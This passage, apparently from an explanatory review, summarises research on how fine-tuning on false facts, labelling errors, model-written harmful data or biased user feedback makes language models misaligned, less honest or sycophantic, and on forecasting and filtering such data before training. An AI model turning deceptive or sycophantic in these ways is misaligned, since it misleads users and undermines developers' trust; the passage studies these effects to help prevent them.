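The researchers then took 12 facts from recent news and trained the model on a false version of each, using two datasets. One came from a model told to assert the falsehood, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. They removed these instructions and stories before training. For 11 of the 12 facts, the story-based dataset caused less misalignment, and it usually left the model's internal representation closer to the false claim. The datasets also differed in wording, so this does not prove that the difference in misalignment comes from conflict between the training data and what the model still represents as true.

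If it is, the labeller's intentions matter less than whether the model recognizes the error. A reviewer who overlooks a subtle flaw may give the same label as one who lies about it. A nearly correct answer that the model would also accept should do little harm, while an honest mistake that the model recognizes as false could do more. More capable models would recognize more of their labellers' mistakes. But a few such mistakes among many correct labels would still suggest a careful labeller more than a malicious one.

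OpenAI's results seem to conflict with this, because subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This may be because models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. GPT-4o may also have recognized many of the subtle errors, since it wrote them.

Training on human-written text has caused much less misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many about villains, domination and abuse. They turned 1,000 documents into question-answer pairs, keeping the original content and tone. Training on these pairs made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned, and about a third of the answers from the model with that rate were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new pairs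 based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 and 10.8% in Gemma 2, and fewer than a tenth of answers were incoherent.

Harmful subject matter is evidently not enough to select an unwanted character. The text may have to present the behaviour as an assistant's answer, or something about model-written phrasing may matter. This is only partly reassuring about human labels, because a wrong demonstration, unlike a web story about a villain, is written as the assistant's answer to a user. None of these experiments mixed real labelling mistakes into otherwise good data at realistic rates, so the effect of accidental errors remains unknown.

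Bad data can also arise without anyone writing it on purpose. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between an assistant and its users, then trained the assistant on the conversations using the users' feedback. When 10% of the simulated users were biased, the assistant became significantly less honest.

### Finding bad data before training

Ordinary content filters screen for harmful text, so they miss harmless-looking falsehoods. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of each of their false-fact datasets. A method based on the original model's activations did detect the falsehoods, but it could not predict which version of a false fact would cause more misalignment.

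In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effect of a whole dataset. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. An AI auditor reads a sample of the data. A second step then scores how coherently the data pushes towards the failure, rather than containing scattered noise, and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already shows it.

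The system scored an AUROC of 0.801 on new datasets and stronger models than those used to build it, where guessing would score 0.5. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly for a prediction. The breadth score contributed most of the system's predictive power, which fits the idea that a general character spreads the damage from one subject to others.

The scores also helped find individual bad examples. In a mixture of 50% good answers, 25% flattering business advice and 25% deliberately poor code, an AI classifier removed bad examples more accurately when it could see the forecast. The researchers then cleaned 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. On multiple-choice tests, misalignment in all four models rose least, or tied for least, after cleaning with the forecast, compared with no cleaning,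 removing half the data at random, or using the classifier without the forecast. Results were mixed when compared with randomly deleting the same number of examples.

In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 with forecast-based cleaning and by 0.13 without cleaning, a difference that could be due to chance. The forecasts are good enough to help decide which datasets to check, but not to certify that a dataset is safe.

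Removing the worst examples achieves little if most of the remaining ones are also bad. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each piece of bad advice contributed to misalignment. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate only from 45% to 40%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a dataset cleaned for one model may still contain the examples that most harm another.

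### What this means for a small dataset

If training mostly selects among characters a model already has, a small clean dataset can be very effective, but so can a small set of consistent errors. Suppose one contributor writes 250 bad health answers with the same fault. They would make up only 0.025% of a dataset of a million examples, but 25% of a dataset of 1,000, which is the share at which OpenAI's health mixture began to cause misalignment. However, experts can check all 1,000 examples and look for faults that one contributor repeats.

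Developers can use the pretrained model to list the labels it gives the least probability. Some of these will be errors that could select a bad character. Others will be correct labels on cases the model gets wrong, including some of the distinguishing examples the developers most need. An expert should examine each label before the developers decide whether to keep it.
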